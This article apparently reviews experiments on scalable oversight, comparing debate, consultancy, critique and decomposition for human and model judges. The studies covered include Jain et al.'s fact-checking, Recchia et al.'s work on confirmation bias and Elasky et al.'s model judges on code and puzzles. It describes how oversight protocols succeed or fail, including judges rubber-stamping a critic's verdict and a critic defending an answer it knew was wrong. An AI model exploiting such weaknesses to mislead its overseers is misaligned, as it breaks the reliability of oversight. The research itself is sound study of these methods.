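|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | An employee | People, one step each | A fixed rule | Accuracy of the verdicts |
| Wu and colleagues | An algorithm | A model trained on people's choices | The same model | Ratings of the book summary |
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | A model | The same model | The same model | Accuracy and faithfulness |
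| Akhter and colleagues | A model, with people checking | People or a model | A model | Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy |

The 81.8% accuracy that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found for factored decomposition therefore can't be compared with a debate judge's score. It measures how often a model answers correctly, and the equivalent in a debate study would be the accuracy of a debater answering alone.

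Researchers could add a judge in several ways, each testing something different. If the judge writes the subquestions and combines the answers, the result depends on how well the judge asks questions. Alternatively, a model could split the question and the judge could read the sub-answers before choosing, as when fact-checkers see an explanation for each part of a claim. This format is close to open consultancy, and the model can steer the judge through its choice of subquestions. If the judge can't see the story, they also couldn't verify the sub-answers unless these came with quotations.

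In Ought's arrangement, people judge the parts and a rule combines their judgments into a verdict, which researchers can score like a debate judge's. But no single person reaches the verdict, and each verdict used about 32 judgments. A fair comparison would give debate the same number of judgments, perhaps by having many judges vote.

Ought's data allow a rough version of that comparison. Participants who saw a claim with quotations for and against it were reading something like a very short debate, and their combined verdicts were 65% accurate. Splitting the argument into subclaims raised accuracy to 69%, with 34 correct verdicts instead of 33, from slightly fewer claims. The people judging main claims in the split version also had more text to read, which may fully explain even that small difference.

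## People given different kinds of AI help, debate among them

In Ought's experiment, people wrote the arguments and other people judged them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used a model to help the judges instead. They asked people whether sentences written by a chatbot were accurate, and gave each group a different kind of help. One group read something close to a debate. The researchers measured every group's accuracy on the same sentences, so the study directly compares debate with kinds of help other than consultancy.

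### A fact-checker that shows its working

The 1,918 sentences came from replies that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had already checked each one, and their majority verdict of "accurate" or "inaccurate" counted as the right answer.

The assistant was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

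1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Pick out the most relevant quotations, word for word.
4. Explain what the evidence implies about each claim, and rate the claim.
5. Rate the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim in it is.

In one example, the assistant checked a sentence that called strawberries a good source of vitamin C. It split the sentence into two claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs. For the second claim, it quoted one source for how much adults need (40 mg a day) and another for how much strawberries contain (58.8 mg per 100 grams). It rated both claims accurate, and therefore the sentence as well.

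The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 on average. They used the majority rating as the AI's answer and the share of outputs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 outputs rated a sentence accurate, the AI's answer was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

The AI alone rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online rated 75.1% correctly without the assistant. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was 60.5%, and people were more accurate. Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's ratings where it was confident and passed the other sentences to people. When unaided people decided those sentences by majority vote, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

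Even perfect judges would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%, because they would not have seen many of the AI's mistakes. By these figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The AI was confident about the other 125, so no person would look at them.

### Ten groups of judges

The main experiment tested whether the assistant could help people with the sentences that were hardest for it. Each person was in only one of ten groups, which averaged 72 people and worked under different conditions. Everyone could search the web themselves.

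One group had no assistant, and eight groups saw different parts of the assistant's output. Some saw search results, with or without the chosen quotations, which the researchers called evidence. Others saw the AI's rating, with or without its reasoning and its confidence. The tenth group saw two outputs, complete except for the confidence figure, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Jain and colleagues call this condition debate, and compare it to a single turn in which both sides write at the same time.

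The researchers did not assign any model a position, though. For each side, they chose the best-scoring output from those the model had already produced. The 280 sentences always had outputs for both sides, because a confidence of 62% or less means that at least 38% of the outputs disagreed with the majority. The model therefore wrote each side as an ordinary fact-check, without information about the output that would contradict it.

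Only search results with evidence significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences, to 73.3% from 67.3% without help (p = .023). Search results alone gave 68.7%. Debate gave the lowest accuracy, 64.9%, which was not significantly worse than no help (p = .37) but was significantly worse than search results with evidence (p = .003). One caption in the paper gives the unaided figure as 69.3%, but 67.3% appears repeatedly in the appendix and fits the other results.

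The benefit of evidence over no help is less certain than its advantage over debate. If none of the nine kinds of help worked and the tests were independent, there would still be nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one p-value of .023 or lower. Jain and colleagues also repeated some conditions with new judges who could earn a bonus for accuracy. Those with evidence scored 72.4% and those without help 68.9%, a gap in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = .35).

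Jain and colleagues suggest two reasons why debate did poorly. They hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides, and judges had twice as much to read as in the next longest condition, so they may have stopped paying attention.

The scoring may have hurt debate as well. Judges could also rate a sentence "disputed" or "unsupported", and the researchers counted both as "inaccurate" and "can't confidently assess" as a mistake. The usual debate experiments don't offer "disputed" as an option. A judge who has just read two conflicting fact-checks has an obvious reason to choose it, and would be marked wrong if the sentence was accurate.

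### Help that depends on the AI being right

Average accuracy can hide over-reliance, because judges' gains from following the AI when it is right can offset their losses when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues therefore scored the two kinds of case separately. They counted a form of help as causing over-reliance if judges did significantly worse with it than without it on sentences the AI had rated wrongly.

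| What judges saw | All 280 sentences | AI's rating right | AI's rating wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and ratings | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | about 69% | about 59% |

The approximate figures follow from the paper's overall scores and regression results.

Evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Evidence with reasoning and ratings helped most when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, judges did worse than guessing. Adding the AI's confidence made little difference, even though that confidence was low for all of these sentences and the interface warned that the rating could be incorrect. The bonus for accuracy didn't remove the problem either.

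Debate made no significant difference, whether the AI was right or wrong. Compared with the single output with ratings, it protected judges when the AI was wrong but lost most of the benefit when the AI was right. Jain and colleagues think judges may have ignored the debate. Alternatively, judges may have read both sides and found them equally convincing, which would have left their judgments roughly unchanged.

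How the single output compares with no help depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right in a share r of cases, and judges gain g points in those cases and lose l points in the others, then

change in accuracy = r × g − (1 − r) × l.

For evidence with reasoning and ratings, g is about 14.7 and l about 16.5. With r = 0.605, accuracy rises by about 2.4 points. With the same g and l, accuracy would rise by nearly 12 points if the AI were right 90% of the time, and fall by about one point if it were right half the time, as in consultancy with assigned positions. The same explanation could therefore look very useful in one experiment and slightly harmful in another, even if people responded to it in the same way.

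The measure has weaknesses. It counts a case as wrong when the AI's final rating is wrong, even though the search results behind that rating may be accurate and useful. Judges in the evidence group never saw the rating, so they couldn't follow it directly. Jain and colleagues also measured under-reliance differently from over-reliance, counting every mistake a judge made when the AI was right, even those an unaided person would have made. Under this method, people who had never seen the assistant would be counted as under-relying on it 29% of the time.

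### Practised judges

Jain and colleagues later repeated four of the conditions with the same pool of judges, who by then had more practice at checking facts. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Unaided accuracy on the 280 hardest sentences was 74.1%, slightly higher than judges had earlier achieved with evidence.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. Judges who saw the full output, including ratings and confidence, scored 70.0%, worse than those with no help (p = .004). Without the confidence figure, the output made no significant difference. Practice probably explains the improvement, though some weaker judges may also have stopped taking part. The researchers didn't repeat the debate condition, so it is unclear whether practised judges would have made better use of two conflicting fact-checks.

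The later results also weaken the paper's best-known figure. In an experiment between the two waves, the researchers reached 91.3% accuracy by combining the AI's confident ratings with the majority votes of people who had evidence. They compared this with 89.3% from unaided people, but the unaided votes came from the first experiment, whereas many of the people with evidence had taken part before. When the researchers compared equally practised groups, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence, so practice probably explains most of the two-point gain.

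People may get better at a task while testing AI help with it, so a single session can overstate how much help they will need. Current models would also check facts much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which would raise r and leave fewer cases where people could add anything.

### The decomposition and critique inside the assistant

The assistant split sentences into claims, but judges saw the claims only alongside an explanation of each one. Groups who saw this reasoning scored no better than the group with evidence alone, and their averages were a few points lower. The split may have helped while the explanations misled people, or neither may have had much effect. A group that saw the claims with matching evidence and no explanations would have separated the two effects. Akhter and colleagues' results suggest this would have been the most useful version to test.

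One person saw the whole sentence and all the material about it, and didn't answer the claims separately, so the judges weren't doing factored decomposition. The model that rated each claim could also see the other claims.

No group saw only critiques. An output that rated a sentence inaccurate explained what was wrong with it, much as a critique does, but an output that rated a sentence accurate defended it. The closest to a critique was the debate output that always argued that the sentence was inaccurate. Showing a separate group only that output would have tested critiques on the same sentences with the same scoring. Because this group would also have read objections to accurate sentences, its results would have shown how often critiques lead people to reject them.

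The debaters didn't reply to each other, so the debate can't show whether rebuttal would have helped judges choose between the two outputs. Replies added little in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, but those judges were models and couldn't look anything up. People with a search engine might get more from a reply that pointed out a mistake in the other side's source, since they could check the source themselves.

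### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Free conversation with a model, an even simpler kind of help, produced one of the most encouraging early results. In the trial by Bowman and colleagues, participants could question a chatbot however they liked. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone on both specialist exam questions and timed questions about stories, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Bowman and colleagues called this method a trivial baseline, and suggested that participants did well by cross-examining the model and asking for specific facts.

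Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-examined the transcripts and found a less favorable explanation for the results on the exam questions. Participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages, 4.5 on average compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly (p = .013). They were most accurate when they sent none. The pattern was stronger in transcripts from a repeat of the trial with a better model. The pattern suggests that people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

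That strategy doesn't require anyone to evaluate an argument, and it could also explain some of the gains in the second study by Wen and colleagues. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Answering the known questions and copying the model on the others gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%. If the model improves to 95%, the same strategy gives 97%, only two points better than the model alone. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can.

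The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so the same correlation would appear even if every participant had cross-examined the model carefully. The explanation also doesn't fit the results on the stories, where participants had no prior knowledge and the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. People still beat the model there, perhaps because they could read part of the story and combine that with the model's responses.

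### Arguments for both answers before a conversation

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried to keep participants from relying on knowledge they already had. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions, each with two possible answers, covering contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew it was usually but not always right.

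All participants recorded a first guess, talked freely with the model and then answered again. Before the conversation, half of them also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. That half had a one-turn debate followed by open consultancy, since they could ask the model which answer it favoured.

Participants' first guesses were 55% accurate. After the conversation, those who had read both arguments were 73% accurate and those who had not were 69% accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accepting the model's answer every time would have given 75% accuracy, significantly better than the group without the arguments.

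When the model's answer was wrong, participants answered correctly in only 72 of 192 cases (37.5%), which is worse than guessing. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model happened to support the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from the information it gave. Looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistent.

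People who had read both arguments did better when the model was wrong (p < .001). Kenton and colleagues found a loss in open debate when the model was right, but there was no sign of one here. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned their comparison in advance, however. They had planned a related test of whether the arguments helped people tell when to move towards the model's answer, and it found no significant effect (p = .48). The probabilities people gave after reading both arguments were also slightly less accurate, because these people had less confidence in a model that was usually right.

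The result for wrong answers agrees with what Jain and colleagues found when they showed judges two conflicting outputs instead of one. Seeing a case for each answer seems to make people less likely to follow a mistaken AI. The studies differ on how much harm this does when the AI is right, perhaps because participants in the first study could then ask the model for its own opinion, while judges in the second had only two outputs of equal standing.

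### Guidance on what to look up

Recchia and colleagues gave people far more time in their main experiment. They hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions on much the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, then researched it online for about 20 minutes without using AI. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time.

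Half of them also received a list of six things to look up, which GPT-4 had written and ranked by priority. One question was which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed in one word, and the top two suggestions were to find out what each of the two differing words meant. In this kind of decomposition, the model chooses the subquestions and the person finds the answers.

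The guidance didn't improve participants' accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. In the first of two waves, the guidance group did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant. That difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid a bonus for each right answer and stopped asking people who finished early to keep checking the AI's claims. Over both waves, people with guidance moved less towards the AI's answer than people without it when the answer was right, but just as far when it was wrong.

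GPT-4's poor suggestions were part of the problem. Experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions for the twelve questions it got wrong would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and that only 55% of the suggestions it had marked as high priority would do so. A model that misunderstands a question is poorly suited to choosing what someone else should check, so a separate or stronger model might have written better suggestions.

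Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe whatever supports an existing view. This could happen when people treat the lack of a contradiction as support for the AI, as several participants did in their accounts in the 2026 conference version of *Confirmation Bias*. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

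Some increase in confidence would be reasonable even without bias. Suppose research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and, mistakenly, for 10% of right ones. If the AI is right 75% of the time, someone who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence to

(0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6) ≈ 82%.

They should do this for the wrong answers too, because they can't tell which answers are wrong. To establish bias, the researchers would need to show that people became more confident than their evidence justified. Whether or not people were biased, 20 minutes of checking made them surer of many wrong answers, which is a practical problem.

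Accepting all of the AI's answers would again have scored 75%, slightly more than either group. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers and averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answers may have helped the weakest participants and held back the strongest, but the group of ten was too small to establish that, and its members weren't randomly assigned.

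Questions also did badly in *It Matters How You Say It*, a study of advice styles by Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026). In the study, 98 people judged 40 factual claims and could ask for advice in one of eight styles. The researchers wrote the advice by hand from evidence they knew to be relevant. A plain statement of that evidence and a step-by-step explanation both improved accuracy significantly. Probing questions about what was missing did not improve accuracy, and they took people about 18 seconds longer per claim than the plain statement. Advice that raised competing interpretations did not improve accuracy significantly either, and participants disliked it most.

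People became more confident after every style of advice, including styles that didn't make them more accurate. The comparison between styles is only exploratory, because each style came with its own fixed set of five claims, and some sets may have been easier to advise on. Participants also learned after each claim whether they had been right, so they could discover which advice to distrust. A person overseeing a model on questions nobody can answer wouldn't get that feedback.

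## Adding a critic to consultancy on code and logic puzzles

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested consultancy, a single critique and full debate on the same problems, with models as judges instead of people, and scored all three by macro-F1. Jain and colleagues had not tested a critique on its own or a debate with replies.

### Four versions of the same case

A strong model, the proposer, writes one answer to each problem, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. The judge sees the whole problem but can't run code or see the hidden tests. What else it reads depends on the format:

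- the answer alone
- the answer and its author's defence of it, which is open consultancy
- the answer and a critic's opening, in which a second copy of the strong model checks the answer, says whether it agrees and gives its reasons
- the answer, the critic's opening and further speeches from both sides, which is full proposer–critic debate

In full debate, both sides write each speech at the same time, so they can respond only to the previous round. The critic-only format resembles critique-assisted evaluation, but it includes sound answers as controls and a final verdict, both of which OpenAI's main experiments lacked.

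Elasky and colleagues reused the same answers across formats, so a difference in score should come from the added text. However, some of the Gemini consultancies started from a different answer.

The 976 code problems come from CodeContests+, a collection of programming-contest problems with hidden tests. The 120 logic puzzles come from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids connected by an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

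Each of the five pairings matched a strong model with a weaker judge from the same family. Working alone, the strong models solved between 61% and 74% of the problems. The judges for the code problems solved 52% to 65%, but the two judges for the puzzles, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 29% and 13%.

### What the critic added

In June 2026, the researchers rewrote their post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and added three pairings on competition mathematics. The judges' macro-F1 scores were:

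| Task | Strong model / judge | Answer alone | With defence | With critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
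| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On the first three pairings, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points, though the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7 points with a simpler judge prompt. On the other two code pairings, debate made no detectable difference, but the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 points for gpt-oss and 5 for the smaller Qwen pairing.

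Debate improved on consultancy mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, and its judge accepted roughly 61% of those after consultancy and 33% after debate. It rejected about 5% of the correct programs in both formats. Wrongly accepted answers also fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts for Gemini, and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus.

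When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it wrongly accepted 16.0% of answers, slightly fewer than after a debate. But it also wrongly rejected 21.0%, because it often couldn't work out the puzzle's rule and took a correct grid for a mistake. Adding either a defence or a debate nearly eliminated those rejections. So for this pairing, debate was better than consultancy at keeping wrong answers out, but no better than showing the judge the answer alone. If wrong acceptances matter more in training than wrong rejections, this gain is less impressive than the F1 score suggests.

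The mathematics results raise a similar problem, because much of debate's apparent advantage comes from the harm done by consultancy. Debate clearly beat consultancy on two of the three pairings, but in all three the judge did worse with the author's defence than with the answer alone. Debate improved on the answer alone only for the larger Qwen pairing. It did no better for gpt-oss and did worse for the smaller Qwen pairing.

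The original version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* also gave a good reason not to use these problems. It reported that models often reached the correct final number through nonsensical steps. A critic who exposes such a step has found a real flaw, but a judge who rejects the answer because of it will be marked wrong.

### One critique instead of a debate

Removing the later speeches rarely changed the judge's verdict on the three pairings where debate helped in the original experiment. The judge gave the same verdict with the critic's opening as with the full debate in 99.2% of cases for Gemini, 94.1% for Opus and 96.3% for the larger Qwen pairing. The single critique used about half as many tokens as the full debate.

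With the smaller Qwen pairing, the speeches did change verdicts, 104 from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but they didn't improve the judge's score.

This agrees with what Arnesen and colleagues found on hidden stories. But the percentages make this evidence against rebuttal look stronger than it is, because most of these debates contained no disagreement. The critic was free to agree, and did so for 77% of the larger Qwen model's programs, 79% of Opus's puzzles and 70% of Gemini's. In those cases both sides supported the same answer in the remaining rounds.

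For the larger Qwen pairing, the critic disputed about 222 programs and the later speeches changed 36 verdicts, so they changed at most 16% of the verdicts on disputed programs. For Opus, they changed at most 28% of the verdicts on disputed logic puzzles, but that is only seven verdicts. The changes roughly cancelled out, so there is still no sign that rebuttals helped. A fairer test would look only at the disputed answers, but the logic puzzles have too few of them, with 25 for Opus and 36 for Gemini.

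Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to labelling answers with models that get no further training. Training might teach debaters to use the later rounds better, or those rounds might provide useful training data even if they don't change the verdict.

### When a critic should help

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for the gains. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. It isn't enough that models find checking easier than solving, since that was true of every strong model in the original experiment, including the two that didn't help their judges.

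To test the second condition, they had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the program or working out the puzzle's rule. The table shows how often judges had done so, alongside the critic's own macro-F1, calculated from the paper's counts of how often critics were right and wrong.

| Pairing | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's, answer alone | Checked: answer alone | Checked: defence | Checked: critique | Checked: full debate |
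|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, logic | 0.90 | 0.72 | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus, logic | 0.74 | 0.62 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Larger Qwen, code | 0.86 | 0.66 | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss, code | 0.73 | 0.79 | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Smaller Qwen, code | 0.74 | 0.73 | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The first three critics were 12 to 20 points better than their judges, and the judges nearly always checked. The gpt-oss critic was worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was about equal to its judge. The judges paired with these last two critics also checked much less once they had a critique to summarise.

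In every pairing, therefore, the two conditions were either both met or both unmet, so these five cases don't show how much, if at all, a good critic would help a careless judge. The checking rates also depend on one model's reading of the verdicts, and no person has verified a sample. The fall from 67% to 16% is too large to be sampling chance, but it might partly reflect how that judge writes its verdicts.

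The scores suggest a simpler explanation, that judges mostly adopted the critic's verdict. The three judges that improved with a critique all scored within 0.03 of their critic. The larger Qwen judge scored 0.846, slightly below the 0.856 its critic would have scored without a judge. The rewritten post concedes that the judge's behaviour is "likely just rubber stamping". For that pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong.

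Those recall figures don't prove that judges copied, because a problem that fools the critic will often fool the judge too, especially when both come from the same model family. But if the judge adds nothing to the critic's verdict, developers could drop the judge to save money. A judge is worth keeping because the critic may not be trustworthy, but nobody in this experiment tried to mislead the judge.

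### The example debates

The paper illustrates its explanation with three transcripts, printed in full in an appendix. They don't fit the explanation very well.

One program was supposed to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. It accepted any s from n upwards, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The larger Qwen judge approved it when shown only the program. After the debate, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program. *When does debate help a weak judge?* credits the critic with pointing out the correct minimum and a failing case.

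In the transcript, however, the critic's official position is that the program is correct. In notes before one of its speeches, it works out the true minimum and recognises that the program may fail. It still defends the program because it was instructed not to change position. The judge marked both the proposer and the critic wrong.

In the successful logic example, the critic noticed that the proposed grid contained two copies of the input, but then argued against its own objection and agreed with the proposer. The judge saw that none of the examples had two copies and again marked both sides wrong.

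These judges really did check, which counts against pure copying. But they succeeded by overruling a critic who had endorsed a wrong answer, so they are poor examples of a judge learning from a critic's better verdict. The tree example also shows a weakness in the rules. A critic can choose its side at the start, but must then keep arguing for that side even after finding out that the side is wrong.

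In the third transcript, a gpt-oss judge rightly dismisses a critic's objection, though the paper presents this as a judge ignoring a correct one. The critic claimed that the program mishandled an input of 0. The paper says the judge invented a line of code that handles this input, but that line is in the program printed in the transcript, and the critic had misread the code. The program did fail the hidden tests, but for a reason that neither the critic nor the judge found.

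Three transcripts out of thousands can't overturn the averages, but they are a reason for more caution about the explanation of why debate works than about the finding that scores went up, especially since a model also did the large-scale reading of transcripts.

### A better judge or a simpler prompt

Elasky and colleagues reran the verdicts for the larger Qwen pairing on code with a simpler judge prompt and a stronger judge, the same size as the debaters. The original prompt had told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to trace an example, to reject only on a concrete failing input, and to lean towards "correct" if in doubt.

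| Judge and prompt | Answer alone | With defence | With critique | Full debate | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

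Scores with a critic barely changed, while scores without one rose by up to 14 points. About half of the original gain was therefore due to a prompt that lowered the judge's scores when it worked without a critic. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge this and treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate of the gain.

The original prompt seems to have encouraged judges to invent bugs. In one debate, both sides correctly said that a program worked. The judge rejected it, claiming that a position of −1 would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line just above prevented that.

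The simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss's scores in all four formats, partly because more of its verdicts were in a form the software couldn't read. The researchers didn't rerun the logic puzzles, so the gains of 14 and 16 points there may also depend on the prompt.

The stronger judge still gained 5 or 6 points from a critique, even though the critic was a copy of the same model. A second look with different instructions can apparently help even when the critic is no more capable than the judge. The result also means that using a weaker judge can be enough to make debate look better in an oversight experiment. Whether that is misleading depends on how large the capability gap between models and their overseers will be in practice.

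### The test with two consultants

Debate gives the judge more text and uses more computation than consultancy, so the extra computation might explain the gain. To rule this out, Elasky and colleagues ran consultancies with two consultants on the code problems. They write in the main text that doubling the computation "does not close the gap to debate", and report a difference of +0.021 with p = 0.24 for the larger Qwen pairing. If these figures compare the two-consultant format with debate, the two were statistically indistinguishable, which contradicts the claim.

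According to the appendix, the comparison is between two consultants and one. On 973 problems, the second consultant made no detectable difference: macro-F1 was 0.717 with two and 0.695 with one. With the smaller Qwen pairing, the second consultant made the judge significantly worse, lowering the score from 0.694 to 0.638.

Debate scored 0.833 on nearly the same problems as the larger pairing, about 12 points above two consultants, so the claim is probably right, although the printed p-value doesn't test it. The researchers ran this check only with the original prompt. The simpler prompt raised the score with one consultant to 0.774, a much larger gain than adding a second consultant produced.

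Each consultant wrote and defended its own program without seeing the other's, and the judge gave a verdict on each, so the second consultant didn't provide a second opinion. In Arnesen and colleagues' double consultancy, by contrast, the judge read both sides before choosing.

The paper's token counts provide a better argument against the computation theory. On the larger Qwen pairing, a judge with a single critique scored 15 points higher than ordinary consultancy while using fewer tokens per problem (about 31,000 versus 38,000), so extra computation can't explain the improvement.

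### An earlier study with the opposite result

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had reported mostly negative results for the same kind of debate. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and won in one. Showing the judge only the answers worked at least as well as either format in nearly every condition. The judges were small models, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B.

The worst results came from a version in which two proposers each defended their own program. When both programs were wrong, the judge, GPT-5-nano, gave the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako thought the judge was too credulous, accepting that one of two confident debaters had to be right.

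The May paper blames the benchmark instead. An automated review found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks, most often an ambiguous specification. A critic could then be right that a program would fail its tests when the tests were at fault. However, the earlier study had already used a partly cleaned version of the benchmark. Faulty tests also don't explain why debate did so much worse than consultancy on the same tasks, unless debate is especially sensitive to them. The researchers believe it is, but they haven't rerun the old models on the fully cleaned version.

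The two studies also differ in their models, tasks and measure. The researchers dropped some datasets because the answer keys were unreliable and others because the models solved almost every problem. Those reasons are sensible, but they mean that debate has been tested on a fairly narrow set of problems.

### Does macro-F1 favour debate?

Julian Michael, who had helped develop the consultancy baseline, raised two objections in the discussion under the post. The first was that even a judge who is guessing can score higher on macro-F1 by giving a balanced mix of verdicts. Consultancy makes judges agree with the consultant more often, so it could score worse than debate even when neither helps the judge.

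If a share π of the answers is right and a judge accepts answers at random with probability p, its macro-F1 will be about

πp / (π + p) + (1 − π)(1 − p) / (2 − π − p).

When half the answers are right, a guesser who accepts half of them scores 0.50, and one who accepts 90% scores about 0.40. Michael put the second figure at 0.18, which is too low, but he was right that it is below 0.50.

The researchers agreed that this was a problem with the preprint and calculated its size for the larger Qwen pairing on code. In that set, 73.7% of the programs were correct, and the judge accepted 79.0% after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Guessing at those rates would give 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, compared with the 14 points observed.

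They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Any guesser scores zero on average, however often it says yes. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend J for choosing judges, or balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1) / 2 and ranks judges identically. Debate's gains over consultancy on three measures, in percentage points, were:

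| Task and pairing | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini | 14.0 | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| Logic, Opus | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Code, larger Qwen | 14.1 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Code, gpt-oss | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Code, smaller Qwen | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| Maths, larger Qwen | 15.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Maths, gpt-oss | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Maths, smaller Qwen | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

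The same five gains are statistically significant on balanced and ordinary accuracy, so the choice of measure didn't create them, but it did affect their size. For the larger Qwen pairing in mathematics, a gain of 15.5 points falls to 6.3 or 2.5, depending on which of these two measures is used.

One example the researchers gave in defence of macro-F1 does not match their data. They wrote that Opus 4.5 always agreed with the consultant, which would give it an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The paper's counts show that Opus 4.5 rejected some answers and had an accuracy of about 70%.

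### Is a critic who can agree a debater?

Michael's second objection was that this "doesn't sound like adversarial debate, it just sounds like a scaffolded grader". He thought oversight research needs to test a model that is trying to win, and that anything else is just trying out ways of arranging prompts.

Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates weren't adversarial. Their prompts describe the exercise as a collaborative review in which both sides can win. In the open debates of Kenton and colleagues, the second model had to oppose the first. Elasky and colleagues dropped that requirement at Zachary Kenton's suggestion, because they thought letting the critic choose whether to oppose the first model would give the fairest comparison with open consultancy.

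The researchers plan to train models on both kinds of game. In their collaborative version, the debaters would gain or lose only when they disagreed, except that both would lose if they agreed on a wrong answer. Suppose each gain or loss is one point and the judge is always right. A critic who thinks the answer is right with probability q can expect 1 − 2q points from objecting and −(1 − q) from agreeing, so it should agree only if q is above two-thirds. This would encourage critics to object, which might be useful since they miss more flaws than they invent. A judge who copies the critic would undermine this incentive, because the critic would win whenever it objected.

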